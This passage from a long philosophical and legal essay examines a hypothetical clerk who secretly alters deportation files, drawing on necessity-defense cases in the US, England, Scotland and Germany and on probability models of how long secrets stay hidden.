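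Du Bois's warning applies to the clerk, who after years of politely processing deportations might no longer know whether the obedience or the resistance was the pretence. But the clerk has the altered files as evidence of resistance, while someone who merely disapproves has no such evidence. Dixon, in *Self-Respect & The Obligation to Resist Oppression*, argues that people must at least resist physically, because resistance confined to the mind cannot show them that they value themselves properly. Changing a file meets that requirement. *Self-Respect and Self-Segregation*, which also draws on Du Bois, argues that avoiding a demeaning confrontation need not show a lack of self-respect, especially when people fear for their lives.

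A secret act can probably sustain self-respect, but this does little to justify falsifying records. If the clerk can keep their self-respect without an audience, they can usually do so in a less harmful way, such as secretly giving money to families in hiding. The philosopher Carol Hay, whom Hereth quotes, thinks that in some cases an oppressed person can do no more than recognise that something is wrong, and that even this is much better than nothing. The easier it is to keep one's self-respect in private, the weaker it is as a reason for harming anyone, so Hereth's point about necessity applies to the clerk as well as to Fran.

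In the original case, nobody denies the clerk's own equal status. The clerk might instead preserve something closer to integrity, or loyalty to certain values. In *Quiet Resistance*, Fakhoury finds that much of the value of personal defiance comes from letting people keep respect for their own values under oppressive conditions. That seems right, but it would be odd for the clerk to preserve that respect in a way that left colleagues worse off and gained nothing for the people on the lists.

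### What the clerk might be trying to do

Honor is only one of the things a resister might achieve without ending the wrong. Suppose the office deports 200 people a month, and its officials do rely on the registry. The clerk alters four files a month for six months, until the registry moves to a system the clerk cannot edit. Nobody discovers the alterations. By then the office has deported 1,200 people, but 20 of the 24 people whose files the clerk altered are still in the country. Officials traced the other four through their employers and deported them three months late.

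Whether the clerk's alterations succeeded depends on what the clerk was trying to do. They failed to stop the policy and never had a realistic chance of doing so, but they largely worked as a way to save some people. That second aim is the relevant one for the people who escaped, as it is for a family in hiding whose protectors cannot end an occupation.

However, saving some people counts as success only if fewer people suffer the wrong overall. If the clerk keeps 20 people off the deportation list but the office fills their places to meet a monthly quota of 200, 20 others are deported instead. The clerk has then helped 20 families without reducing the injustice.

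The clerk gained a three-month delay for the four people whom officials traced. Its value depends on what they could do in that time. One might have won an appeal or been there for the birth of a child, while another might have spent the time waiting in fear. Delay can also matter for a whole policy, for instance if an election or a court ruling is due soon. A delay that only postpones the same outcome is worth less, but it still has some value.

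The clerk did badly at keeping clean hands, because staying in the job meant helping with 1,200 deportations. A clerk who resigned on the first day would have kept cleaner hands but saved nobody. Many people distrust the aim of keeping clean hands. *Symbolic protest and calculated silence* (Hill, 1991) reports the suspicion that people who protest without hope only want to be, or appear, morally pure. LSE's *What's the point of protest* (2023) argues that boycotts are worth joining because they work, and that a boycott certain to make no difference would lose its moral appeal, even if joining it still felt good.

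That may go too far. A clerk has a reason to refuse to sign a deportation order even if a colleague will sign it a minute later. But that reason supports only refusing, which the clerk could do without secretly altering anything.

The clerk did not bear witness, since nobody learned what the office was doing or that anyone had objected. The Warsaw fighters did bear witness, although they could not stop the deportations. A clerk who wanted to do the same covertly could copy the lists and hide them for a future court, but this would succeed only if somebody eventually found them.

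### Changing the aim afterwards

There are so many possible aims that a resister can nearly always find one that the act achieved. A clerk who fails to stop a policy can say the aim was to save particular people. If the office deports those people too, the clerk can say the aim was to delay the deportations, and if there was no delay, to take a stand. Statman's claim that resistance "necessarily" protects honor makes this worse, because a condition that every act of resistance meets can't be used to separate good plans from hopeless ones.

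A threshold for the probability of success is especially easy to evade by naming an easier aim. Suppose the threshold is 25%, and the clerk's chance is zero for stopping the policy, 80% for saving at least one person and nearly 100% for preserving self-respect. Whether the scheme passes then depends on which aim the clerk names. The expected-value reading is harder to manipulate because it includes every good the act might do, so renaming the aim doesn't change the total. In the formula from the previous section, switching to an easier aim raises *p* but usually lowers *G*.

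The necessity requirement gives further protection. Under the philosopher Seth Lazar's analysis, which Husak discusses, an act must be compared even with less harmful acts that are less likely to succeed, and its better chance of success must be large enough to justify the extra harm. Husak adds that the act's goal must be valuable.

On this analysis, changing the clerk's aim also changes the alternatives. Altering files may well be the least harmful way to save four people a month, but resigning is a better way to avoid complicity, and copying the lists is a better way to bear witness. A clerk who falls back on one of these other aims after the alterations have failed therefore has to explain why the files needed altering.

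Husak also warns against inventing values to support a conclusion. People who think it wrong to pave the Grand Canyon may say the canyon has intrinsic value, but without a separate argument this only restates their opinion. A clerk who saved nobody and says the alterations were valuable in themselves also needs a separate argument.

People can still change their aims for good reasons. A clerk who hoped to end the policy might learn that this was impossible and carry on in order to save individuals. But carrying on is a new decision, which the clerk has to justify by what the later alterations can achieve. The new aim does not justify the risks the clerk took earlier for a hopeless one, unless the chance of saving individuals was already good enough to justify them.

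Since nobody else can check the clerk's results, the clerk has to set the standard alone. Before altering the first file, the clerk could decide to count a case as a success only if the person is still in the country three months after their removal date, and to stop if fewer than half of the cases succeed.

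## The causal link required by the necessity defense

If the police arrested the clerk, a court would decide what counted as success. The clerk would probably plead necessity, a defense for people who broke the law to avert a greater harm. American courts that recognise the defense require a link between act and result, which they call the causal nexus, and courts elsewhere ask similar questions. Most of the leading cases are about protesters, who usually fail to show this link. The clerk has a better argument here because the alterations don't have to persuade anyone, although they do have to stay hidden.

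### The Tucson tax office

On December 4, 1989, thirty people entered the Internal Revenue Service office in Tucson, Arizona, to protest US involvement in El Salvador. They threw fake blood, chanted that American tax money should stay out of El Salvador, and disrupted the office's work. They ignored several orders to disperse, and the police arrested them. Three of them later argued that they had acted to prevent further bloodshed there. The trial judge accepted that their motives were purely humanitarian but refused to consider a necessity defense.

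Their appeal led to the Ninth Circuit's *United States v. Schoon* (1991), which the court, a federal appeals court for the western states, amended in 1992. The judges required defendants to show four things:

1. They faced a choice of evils and chose the lesser one.
2. The harm they wanted to prevent was imminent.
3. They "reasonably anticipated a direct causal relationship" between what they did and the averting of that harm.
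4. They had no legal alternatives to violating the law.

A defendant who fails to meet any one of these requirements loses the defense. Schwartz (2008), in *Is There a Common Law Necessity Defense in Federal Criminal Law?*, calls the list typical of federal law, and notes that the Supreme Court had avoided deciding whether federal law has a general necessity defense. Most states have some version of the defense.

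The judges explained the third element by treating necessity as a utilitarian defense. Society tolerates the crime because it gains more than it loses, and if the crime cannot avert the harm, society gains nothing. Just war theorists argue similarly against hopeless wars. The judges noted that in traditional cases, such as escaping from a burning jail, stealing food from a cabin when lost in the woods, or demolishing a house to stop a fire from spreading, the unlawful act is ordinarily enough by itself to end the danger. Obstructing a tax office could not by itself end the killing in El Salvador, because Congress, "another volitional actor not controlled by the protestor," also had to change its mind.

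The Ninth Circuit went further than it needed to and ruled out the defense for all "indirect civil disobedience", meaning protest that breaks a law other than the one it opposes. The judges added that a policy Congress has properly adopted cannot count as a harm, and that people can always petition Congress instead. Judge Fernandez, one of the three, agreed with the result but thought earlier decisions barred the court from adopting such a sweeping rule. He also doubted that the defense rests on utility alone.

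The point about petitions is hard to reconcile with the rest of the reasoning. A prisoner isn't expected to stay in a burning cell and hope for rescue, because waiting would probably not work. But the judges acknowledged that in political cases courts do not consider how likely a petition is to work. The unlawful act must have a real chance of success, even though the mere existence of a lawful alternative is enough to defeat the defense. A democratic argument for this is that people who lose a vote shouldn't be able to break the law just because they would probably lose the next one too. But that argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't show which course is more likely to save lives.

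### The arms shipment

In a footnote, the judges imagined protesters who hijacked a truck carrying weapons to El Salvador, or who destroyed the weapons. In that case, they wrote, "the precise evil would have been abated". They left open whether the hijackers could plead necessity.

The judges called this direct civil disobedience, but it doesn't fit their own definition, because the hijackers would break the law against robbery, which they don't object to. The judges' other example of direct disobedience was the lunch-counter sit-ins of the civil rights movement. Those protesters did break the rule they opposed, but ending segregation still required many other people to change their minds or their conduct. So a protest can break the law it opposes without directly preventing anything, and only direct prevention matters for the causal nexus.

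The clerk's case is much closer to the hijackers' than to that of the protesters in Tucson. Nobody objects to the law against falsifying records, but each alteration is meant to keep a particular person off a particular list. The judges also suspected that protesters plead necessity mainly to get their grievances discussed in court. That suspicion would be unfair to the clerk, who would much prefer to avoid a trial.

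The other elements would be harder for the clerk to prove. If the legislature had ordered these deportations, a court following *Schoon* would see no harm to avert. It helps the clerk that the people on the lists have every right to stay, but they might have asserted that right in court, so the clerk would need to show that no judge could have heard them in time.

The necessity defense would require a causal link even if the policy being protested were illegal. In the Fourth Circuit's *United States v. Esther Cassidy, John Schuchardt* (1979), two people threw or poured blood and ashes on the walls and ceiling of the Pentagon to protest nuclear weapons. The judges declined to say whether the weapons were legal. They reasoned that even if the weapons were illegal, and even if the defendants' belief was reasonable, nobody could expect a direct causal relationship between throwing blood and averting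 the harm.

A climate case from Washington State falls between the Pentagon and arms shipment examples. In 2016 Kenneth Ward broke into a pipeline site and closed a valve on a line carrying oil from Canada. In *State v. Ward* (2019), a state appeals court ruled that the trial judge should have let him present a necessity defense to the jury. Washington's defense covers acts meant to "avoid or minimize" a harm, so he did not have to show that he could stop climate change. Closing the valve directly stopped some oil, much as destroying the weapons would have stopped some weapons. But the company could reopen the valve, so most of that oil was probably only delayed. Any larger effect on the climate would have had to come through public opinion, as with the Tucson protest.

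### Needing agreement and needing ignorance

A prosecutor could try to use the reasoning in *Schoon* against the clerk by arguing that the clerk depends on other people, just as the protesters did. An auditor is also a "volitional actor" whom the clerk does not control, and an auditor who spots an altered file in time can undo the rescue.

However, the protest could succeed only if Congress did something new, while the clerk's alteration works as long as the registry carries on as usual. The traditional cases also depend on nobody interfering. Guards might drive the prisoner back into the burning jail, or the cabin's owner might come home and take the food back, but courts don't treat these possibilities as breaking the link between the crime and the rescue.

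The prosecutor's better reply is that a prisoner who runs out of a burning building escapes by running, whereas the people on the clerk's lists are safe only if deportation officers read the false entry and choose to leave them alone. But the officers make that choice without knowing that the entry is false. Criminal courts generally hold that a free, deliberate and informed act by somebody else breaks a causal chain, while an act done in ignorance usually doesn't. A poisoner who gets an unsuspecting nurse to give the fatal dose has killed the patient, and by the same reasoning a clerk who gets unsuspecting officers to pass over a name has saved the person.

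This reasoning can also count against the clerk. An auditor who discovers the forgery and restores the entry acts freely and knowingly, so the discovery interrupts the rescue. Whether the interruption matters depends on when it comes. A prisoner whom the guards recapture an hour after the fire has still escaped the fire. Similarly, if an altered file gives someone time to win an appeal, the benefit is durable, meaning that it survives the forgery's discovery. If the person is still at home only because the office thinks the case is closed, the benefit is reversible, and the auditor can quickly undo it.

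Foreseeable discovery is therefore better treated as lowering the chance of success, sometimes to zero, than as breaking the causal link. For example, if the clerk knows that auditors will check every file on Friday and that all four removal dates fall on the following Monday, the clerk can't reasonably anticipate that the alterations will help, however directly they would have worked without the audit.

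But if discovery is only a matter of odds, the protesters may ask why changing someone's mind isn't also a matter of odds. A protest might have a 30% chance of persuading a wavering minister, which could easily be better than the clerk's odds. The Ninth Circuit made this question harder to answer by discussing directness and likelihood together. It described the causal element as an inquiry into how likely the harm was to be abated, but decided the matter by asking whether anyone else had to act. If only likelihood mattered, some protests would meet the causal requirement, while sabotage sometimes wouldn't.

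One reason to care about directness too is that people who need agreement can usually seek it lawfully, by writing, voting or marching, while nobody can lawfully seek an official's ignorance of a forged file. This supports treating the two differently under the fourth element, which concerns alternatives, but it doesn't show that a promising protest lacks a causal link. The distinction can also count against the clerk, who takes a decision away from the people whose job it is and doesn't tell them, whereas the protesters in Tucson left the final decision to Congress. Someone who cares mainly about democratic authority may find the clerk's forgery worse than splashing paint, even though it is more likely to save somebody.

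### Secrets that have to come out

A clerk who copied the files and sent them to a newspaper would need secrecy while copying and attention afterwards. The leak would protect nobody until editors printed it and officials responded. A secret disclosure is therefore causally more like a protest than like altering a file.

England's Court of Appeal considered a disclosure of this kind in *R v Shayler* (2001). David Shayler worked for MI5, Britain's domestic security service, from 1991 to 1996. He gave documents to the *Mail on Sunday*, which published several articles based on his information in August 1997, including one under his name. He had left the country the day before, and prosecutors charged him under the Official Secrets Act when he returned in 2000. He argued that MI5's incompetence endangered the public and would continue to do so unless someone exposed it.

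The judges accepted that necessity can be a defense to these charges. The Attorney General cited their ruling as the origin of the defense in such cases when he answered a parliamentary question (Hansard, *HL Deb 17 March 2004 vol 659 c45WA*, 2004). But the judges held that Shayler could not rely on the defense. It covers someone who acts to avoid an imminent danger of death or serious injury to himself or to people he reasonably regards himself as responsible for. The act must also be no more than is reasonably necessary, and its harm must not be disproportionate to the harm avoided. Shayler could not say what was going to happen, when, or to whom. The judges found "no close nexus" between his disclosure and the possible injury to the public.

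The judges described a spectrum of cases. At one end, a spy whose kidnappers will murder his wife or child unless he reveals secrets could almost certainly plead necessity. At the other end, where the judges placed Shayler, a disillusioned agent says that somebody, somewhere, might one day suffer if he keeps quiet. They also listed the people Shayler could lawfully have told, including independent commissioners, a parliamentary committee and a counsellor for intelligence staff. The House of Lords dismissed his further appeal in 2002 but left the question of necessity open.

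"Nexus" is used slightly differently in England and America. The Ninth Circuit asked whether the act would avert the harm, while English judges have mostly asked whether the danger drove the defendant to act. In *Abdul-Hussein*, an earlier hijacking case that the Court of Appeal discussed at length, the trial judge had required an almost spontaneous reaction to the threat, which the appeal judges found too strict. In Shayler's case both tests give the same result, because someone who cannot identify the coming harm cannot show that a newspaper article would prevent it.

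English courts have been more generous to people who quietly prevent a specific harm. In *Pommell*, police found a man with a loaded gun under his bed. He said he had taken it from a friend who he feared would kill people, and the courts let him rely on the defense. Taking the gun stopped the friend from using it, whether or not the friend agreed that shooting people was wrong. The man could still rely on the defense even though the friend could have looked for another gun.

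The judges in *Abdul-Hussein* also considered whether Anne Frank would have had a defense if she had stolen a car to escape from Amsterdam. They thought English law would not have denied her one on the ground that she should have waited for the Gestapo to knock. Their point was about timing, but the example is also a covert act that could succeed only if nobody on the road recognised her, and her chances in an occupied country would have been poor. It would be strange to grant her the defense despite the timing and then refuse it because she was unlikely to get past the checkpoints.

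Unlike Shayler, the clerk can identify who is threatened and when, since each file has a name and a removal date. The severity of the harm might be a bigger obstacle. In England the clerk would have to show that deportation exposed these people to death or serious injury, and losing a home or a job would not be enough.

### Some prospect

Scottish judges have stated the causal requirement in the weakest terms. On June 8, 1999, Angela Zelter, Ulla Roder and Ellen Moxley boarded the *Maytime*, a vessel moored in Loch Goil and connected with Britain's Trident nuclear submarines. *Sheriff Gimblett's Report on the Greenock Trial* lists the charges, which included damaging equipment on board and dropping computers and fax machines into the loch. Gimblett, the trial judge, told the jury to acquit all three. The Lord Advocate, Scotland's chief prosecutor, then asked the High Court of Justiciary to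 rule on the law, and in March 2001 it held that necessity did not justify what they had done.

Despite that result, the ruling helps covert resisters in two ways. According to the summary in *Lord Advocate's Reference (No. 1 of 2000)*, a defendant may act to protect strangers, and those strangers may be far from the scene as long as they are within the reasonably foreseeable area of risk. The prosecution seems to have wanted a much stricter rule. Under an argument against the women, which the campaign group published as Trident Ploughshares' *High Court of Justiciary*, the endangered person had to be positively identified and have some relation to the accused. That rule would have defeated the clerk's defense at the outset, because the clerk does not know the people on the lists.

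The ruling also requires the defendant to have had reason to think, at the time, that the act had "some prospect" of removing the danger, a phrase the prosecution had used. This test is much easier to meet than one requiring a direct causal relationship, and the act doesn't have to work alone. A protester with a small but real chance of changing a minister's mind would seem to pass. Most protesters would still lose, because Scottish law also requires an immediate danger and the lack of a reasonable lawful alternative. The easier test therefore helps someone facing removal on Monday far more than someone worried about nuclear war.

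### Pig barns and climate protests

Section 34 of the German Criminal Code justifies an otherwise criminal act that averts a present danger to a legally protected interest. There must be no other way to avert the danger, the protected interest must substantially outweigh the one the act harms, and the act must be an appropriate means. German courts also require the act to be suitable (*geeignet*) for averting the danger. After the Second World War, these courts judged doctors who said they had taken part in killing patients in order to save others.

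Suitability was one of the main disputes in a case about three animal-rights activists who secretly entered barns and filmed the conditions there. The barns held pigs, according to a Dutch trade report, Pig Business' *Dierenactivisten bereiden grote campagne voor om in stallen te filmen*. The appeal court in Naumburg upheld the activists' acquittals on February 22, 2018. *Strafbarkeit sogenannter „Stalleinbrüche“* (2018), by the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, sets out the reasoning and the objections to it.

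The court accepted the filming as a suitable way to avert the danger, even though it freed no pigs. It regarded the breaches of animal-welfare law as a continuing danger, and held that an act may avert such a danger later. The film met this test because it could reduce the danger to animals in future. Because its benefit would come later, the activists could not also claim to have been defending others under section 32. There was no finding that they meant to help the animals that were in the barns at the time.

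Two critics, Scheuerl and Glock, replied that delayed help is not enough. About four months passed between the filming and the authorities' intervention, and they thought this delay had greatly reduced the chance of rescue. They believed the activists should have reported their findings immediately. This is a serious objection under German law, which requires someone with several suitable means to choose the one most likely to succeed. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste also doubt that delayed help should count, because section 34 exists for situations that call for immediate action.

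The film also depended on officials, who had to watch it and then enforce the rules. This looks like the further step by a "volitional actor" that defeated the protesters in Tucson, but Congress was free to keep its policy, whereas the German officials were supposed to enforce an existing law. The activists needed to supply evidence that officials would find hard to ignore, not to change anybody's opinion about how pigs should live. The lower court had found that the authorities would not pursue such breaches without clear evidence.

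There is some tension in this argument, because the activists could bypass the authorities only because complaining to them was hopeless, yet their film could work only if the authorities acted on it. Both claims can be true if the evidence makes a difference, as when an inspector who has ignored a letter can't ignore a recording. A leaker in the clerk's position would likewise have to explain why telling the ministry was useless and why the ministry would still respond to copies of its own files.

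Barn trespassers do not always win in German courts. *Stalininbrüche punishable by animal rights activists*, a meat-industry report, recounts that in September 2018 another appeal court upheld the conviction of an activist whom a turkey farmer had caught in the first barn.

Climate protesters have had less success with this defense. On July 29, 2022, the appeal court in Celle rejected the claim that a defendant was justified in damaging property to draw attention to the dangers of climate change, a case that *Newsletter 01 2023* (2023) lists under civil disobedience. The pig-barn film gave officials information they had lacked and could use, whereas damaging property draws attention to a danger that people have already heard of and can still ignore. Some German judges have nevertheless been willing to consider attention a suitable means. A trial judge who convicted a road-blocker later that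 year thought it might be one, since it could lead to faster climate measures.

Courts often don't need to decide whether a protest would work. In *Keine Rechtfertigung von Verkehrsblockaden durch Klimakleber durch das Widerstandsrecht* (2023), the BayObLG, Bavaria's highest court, considered the case of an activist who had glued himself to a Munich street to demand a law against food waste. The court rejected his section 34 defense because he could have used milder, lawful means, such as speech, assembly, petitions or founding a party. The chance to petition Congress was similarly enough to defeat the defense in Tucson.

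In AG Flensburg's *Urteil vom 07.11.2022* (2022), a district court acquitted an activist who had occupied a tree in a forest to stop its felling. The occupation directly prevented the felling, because nobody could safely cut the tree down with someone in it, but saving one tree makes almost no difference to the climate. An appeal court overturned the acquittal in August 2023.

### How likely success must be

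None of these tests requires that the act succeeded. The Ninth Circuit and the Fourth Circuit ask what the defendant could reasonably anticipate, and the Scottish judges ask what the defendant had reason to think at the time. The Model Penal Code, a template for American state law that Schwartz quotes, begins with what the defendant believed to be necessary. So if the clerk had good reason to expect that altering a file would keep someone off a list, but an unannounced audit ruined the plan, the failure alone would not defeat the defense.

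Courts say less about how good the chance must be, and they usually describe it in words rather than percentages. German law comes closest to a definition. The Wissenschaftliche Dienste explain that a means is suitable if success is not wholly unlikely, and unsuitable if it improves the chance of rescue only trivially or not at all. This test compares the chance of rescue if the person acts with the chance if they don't. If someone on the clerk's lists already has a 40% chance of escaping deportation, an alteration that raises it to 41% probably fails the test, while one that raises another person's chance from zero to 20% probably passes.

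A 20% chance would probably also count as "some prospect" in Scotland. An American court following *Schoon* might require better odds, because the examples in *Schoon* are escapes and firebreaks that usually work. But it would be odd to treat 20% as too low in every case. A prisoner who was certain to die if he stayed in his cell during a fire, and who fled with a 20% chance of surviving, would surely keep the defense.

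## How the risk of discovery lowers the chance of success

The clerk's scheme works only while nobody at the registry notices it, so the longer it has to run, the less likely it is to last. Suppose the chance that someone discovers the alterations is 5% each month, however long the scheme has been running. The clerk then has a 95% chance of getting through one month and about a 90% chance of getting through two (0.95 × 0.95). If the monthly risk is *h*, the chance of staying hidden for *T* months is (1 − *h*)ᵀ, which for the clerk is 54% after 12 months and 29% after 24.

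The clerk and the 5% monthly risk of discovery are both invented, but any constant risk builds up in the same way. Many people would accept that risk for one month, yet by month 14 the scheme is more likely than not to have been discovered. How much that matters depends on what happens to the rescued people after discovery.

### What discovery undoes

A durable benefit, such as an appeal won with the extra time, remains after discovery, but a reversible one lasts only as long as the office thinks the case is closed.

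In the durable case, a month's four rescues count only if the clerk is still undiscovered at the end of that month. The first month therefore contributes 4 × 0.95, or 3.8 people on average, and the second 4 × 0.95², or 3.6. The expected total over *T* months is 4(1 − *h*)[1 − (1 − *h*)ᵀ]/*h*, which gives about 35 people in 12 months and 54 in 24. It can never exceed 76, because the clerk completes an average of 19 months before discovery, with four rescues in each.

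If discovery undoes everything, the clerk saves either all the people or none. The expected number saved over *T* months is 4*T*(1 − *h*)ᵀ, which is about 26 for 12 months (48 × 54%) and about 28 for 24 months (96 × 29%).

| Months | Chance of staying hidden | Expected number saved, durable benefits | Expected number saved, reversible benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 74% | 20 | 18 |
| 12 | 54% | 35 | 26 |
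| 24 | 29% | 54 | 28 |
| 36 | 16% | 64 | 23 |

If the benefits are reversible, the second year adds only two people on average, and the third year lowers the expected total. The best stopping point is after 19 or 20 months. By month 19 the clerk has protected 76 people. Another month has a 95% chance of adding four more and a 5% chance of losing all 76, so the expected gain and the expected loss are both 3.8 people. After month 20, the expected loss from each extra month exceeds the expected gain. The people already on the safe list bear that risk, without having been asked, for the sake of people whose names haven't come up yet.

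This assumes that the danger ends when the clerk stops, but a forged entry stays in the file, and an auditor could find it years later. If the 5% risk continued indefinitely, every reversible rescue would eventually fail, so the clerk would have achieved only a delay, though a fairly long one on average.

Many real benefits start out reversible and become durable. Suppose each person needs three more months of concealment to get an appeal heard, and is safe after that. The clerk could then expect to save about 30 people with a 12-month scheme and 46 with a 24-month one. These numbers are much closer to the durable case because three months is short compared with the average life of the scheme. If the appeal took three years, the clerk could expect to save very few people.

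### The threshold and the running total

On the threshold reading, time counts against the clerk. If the scheme must have at least a 25% chance of staying hidden throughout, a plan to run it for 27 months just passes and a plan for 28 months fails. Yet with durable benefits the 28th month still adds about one person to the expected total. On the expected-value reading that is a reason to continue, unless the extra month's risk to other people outweighs it. (Counting retaliation can bring the break-even point forward a long way.)

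It also matters whether the threshold applies to each part of a plan or to the whole plan. Ten couriers with poor individual chances passed a threshold together because only one had to arrive, whereas the clerk's scheme ends if it is discovered in any month. Each month has a 95% chance of passing without discovery, so a clerk who considers only the next month will always pass the threshold.

The month-by-month view is partly right. A clerk who has survived 27 months has a 95% chance of surviving the 28th, not a 24% chance, because the earlier risks are over. But a clerk who can see from the start that this reasoning will be just as persuasive every month has in effect chosen the long plan, which has a 71% chance of exposing colleagues to an investigation within two years. It seems fair to judge the whole plan before it begins, and also to judge each decision to continue.

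### When the monthly risk does not stay the same

A constant *h* is the simplest assumption, but it probably understates the clerk's risk. Suppose the clerk confides in a friend who does nothing to help but also has a 5% chance each month of giving the scheme away. The chance of lasting a year falls from 54% to 29%, and the expected number of durable rescues falls from 35 to 26.

Accomplices who do help speed up the work but also raise the risk of discovery. Three clerks who alter four files each a month, and who each have a 5% monthly chance of exposing all three, have only a 16% chance of lasting a year. If the benefits are durable, they still save more people on average in that year than a lone clerk would, about 61 against 35, because they work three times as fast. If the benefits are reversible, they save fewer, about 23 against 26. If both schemes run until discovered, and the benefits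 are durable, the three clerks save about 72 people and the lone clerk 76. The accomplices therefore don't raise the long-run total, but they help people sooner, which matters a great deal to someone due to be removed next week.

Repetition can raise the risk too, because every altered file is one more thing for somebody to notice. If the monthly risk starts at 5% and rises by half a percentage point each month, the chance of lasting one year is 38% and of lasting two years 6%. The expected number of durable rescues is 32 after one year and 40 after two. For reversible rescues it falls from 18 after one year to 6 after two, so a clerk who carries on for a second year cuts the expected total by two-thirds.

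Scrutiny tends to be uneven over time. One audit with an even chance of finding the alterations lowers their chance of staying hidden as much as 13 or 14 ordinary months do. A clerk who spreads this risk evenly over the year may get the yearly total about right but badly underestimate the risk in the month of the audit.

### Grimes's formula for keeping a secret

The best-known attempt to estimate how long secrets last comes from a physicist who wanted to test conspiracy theories, such as the belief that NASA faked the moon landings. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, supposes that *N* people share a secret, that each has a small chance *p* of giving it away in any year, whether deliberately or by accident, and that one leak is enough to expose it. The chance that at least one of them leaks in a given year is

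*φ* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

and the chance that the secret has come out by year *t* is

*L* = 1 − exp(−*tφ*).

When the number of people keeping the secret stays constant, the calculation takes the same form as the clerk's. A secret that has lasted ten years is as likely to be exposed in the next year as it was in its first.

Grimes estimated *p* from three secrets that insiders had exposed, assuming that each had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. The first was PRISM, the internet surveillance program of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which stayed secret for about six years in an agency of 30,000 people. The second was the Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service left Black men with syphilis untreated. Grimes assumed that it involved 6,700 people and stayed secret for 25 years. The third was the FBI's use of unsound forensic science, which involved 500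 people and stayed secret for six years.

The resulting leak rates per person per year were 4.09 in a million for PRISM, 4.20 in a million for Tuskegee and 245 in a million for the FBI. Grimes used the lowest rate, which favors conspirators. At that rate, 2,531 people could keep a secret for five years with at most a 5% chance of exposure, but only 125 people could keep one for a century.

Five weeks later, *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) fixed a mistake in how the original formula had been used. The formula holds only for a constant number of people, but Grimes had also applied it to groups whose members die off. Some of his curves therefore showed the probability of exposure falling over time, which is impossible because a secret cannot become unexposed. The corrected version adds up the changing risk over time: *L* = 1 − exp(−∫*φ*(*t*)d*t*). *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature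 of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* (Grimes, 2021) applies this version to a growing group. A COVID-19 hoax involving only the staff of public health bodies would reach an even chance of exposure after 171 weeks. If it also involved the rapidly growing number of COVID researchers, it would take 50 weeks.

A smaller problem is that the 2016 calculations still use *φ*, a yearly probability, as though it were a rate. Since a probability can't exceed one, the calculations give even a conspiracy of unlimited size a 37% chance of lasting a year. The difference is negligible for small groups.

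### What the critics found

Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, criticizes Grimes's estimate on several grounds. All three secrets in the sample came out, and nobody knows how many others never did. Grimes also used the size of the institution as the number of people who knew the secret, although most NSA employees may have known nothing about PRISM. The philosopher M Dentith, whose critique Hagen develops, adds that the three secrets were exposed by people who worked near the conspirators, found out, and objected, not by the conspirators themselves.

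The two main errors bias the estimate in opposite directions. Studying only exposed secrets overstates how often secrets leak, and counting the whole staff as people who knew the secret understates how likely each person is to leak it. Grimes acknowledges the first error and thinks his cautious choices more than make up for it. They may, but nobody can check this without knowing how many secrets have stayed hidden.

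Hagen also denies that one leak is enough. In 2006, Mark Klein, a technician at the telephone company AT&T, described the company's cooperation with the NSA. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also raised the alarm. Little changed until Edward Snowden produced documents in 2013.

Hagen also objects that the Tuskegee deception lasted 40 years. Grimes started counting only in 1947, when penicillin had become an effective treatment, as if deceiving the men had been ethical until then. Hagen is surely right about the ethics, but goes too far in treating the 40 years as simple proof that the whole analysis fails. Putting 40 years into the formula lowers the Tuskegee leak rate only modestly, from 4.2 to about 2.6 in a million. Even at Grimes's lowest rate, a secret shared by 6,700 people has about a one-in-three chance of lasting 40 years, so the model would lead us to expect one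 such case.

### From a state secret to a watched office

The lowest of these rates gives a single person about a four-in-a-million chance of exposure per year. The clerk's assumed chance is 46%, more than 100,000 times higher. Even the FBI rate gives one person only about a 1-in-4,000 chance per year. A clerk would be seriously mistaken to feel safe because of these figures.

Grimes's model covers only leaks from inside and deliberately leaves out discovery by outsiders. For a clerk who has told nobody, discovery by other people is nearly all of the risk. In two of Grimes's three cases, the people in charge also had little wish to discover anything. Frederic Whitehurst, who exposed the FBI's forensic failings, had first written hundreds of letters to superiors who ignored them, whereas the clerk's superiors would act on the first letter reporting the clerk.

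This also makes Hagen's point about leaks weaker in the clerk's case. A government can deny an accusation for years if nobody has documents to prove it, but a supervisor who hears a rumor about altered files can compare the copies. One leak may well be enough in the registry, even though it wasn't at the NSA.

The philosopher David Coady points out, and Hagen repeats, that a conspiracy can succeed even if it is later exposed, as long as it stayed secret for long enough. This point applies more directly to the clerk, and it is the idea behind durable benefits. An estimate of success therefore needs more than an accurate rate of exposure.

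### Hiding people in the Netherlands

The German occupation of the Netherlands is a closer comparison, because the authorities were searching for people in hiding. According to *People in hiding (in numbers)*, from the Dutch institute for war documentation (NIOD), about 25,000 Jews went into hiding and about a third of them were later arrested. If they hid for two years on average, that would correspond to a constant risk of arrest of about 1.7% a month.

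The two-year period is an assumption, and the estimate that a third of those in hiding were caught is also uncertain. Anne Frank House's *Comment by the authors* explains that about 12,000 Jews appear in the sources as punishment cases. Most were people caught in hiding, but some had broken a curfew or failed to wear the yellow star. If all 12,000 were counted as caught, out of 25,000 people in hiding, the share would rise to nearly half and the monthly risk to about 2.7%.

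Both figures are below the clerk's 5%, but they are averages over very different places. Braun (2016), in *Religious Minorities and Resistance to Genocide*, asked why Jews evaded deportation more often in some places than in others. He mapped 93% of Dutch Jews and the country's churches, and used spatial regressions to account for the tendency of neighboring places to resemble each other. Jews were more likely to evade deportation if they lived near a minority church, meaning a Catholic church in a mainly Protestant region or a Protestant church in a mainly Catholic one.

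Minority churches might have stood in more tolerant towns, so Braun made comparisons within municipalities and also used the spread of Catholicism outwards from Delft, a center of missionary work. The pattern held, and doctrine does not easily explain it, because the same church helped more where it was the minority.

*Deviance and High Risk Mobilization* (Braun 2014) connects the pattern to the risk of discovery. Rescue networks were vulnerable to betrayal and infiltration, and Braun argues that belonging to an unpopular church screened out people with little commitment. If so, the risk depends on who the accomplices are as well as how many there are, and the earlier assumption that each one adds the same 5% is too crude.

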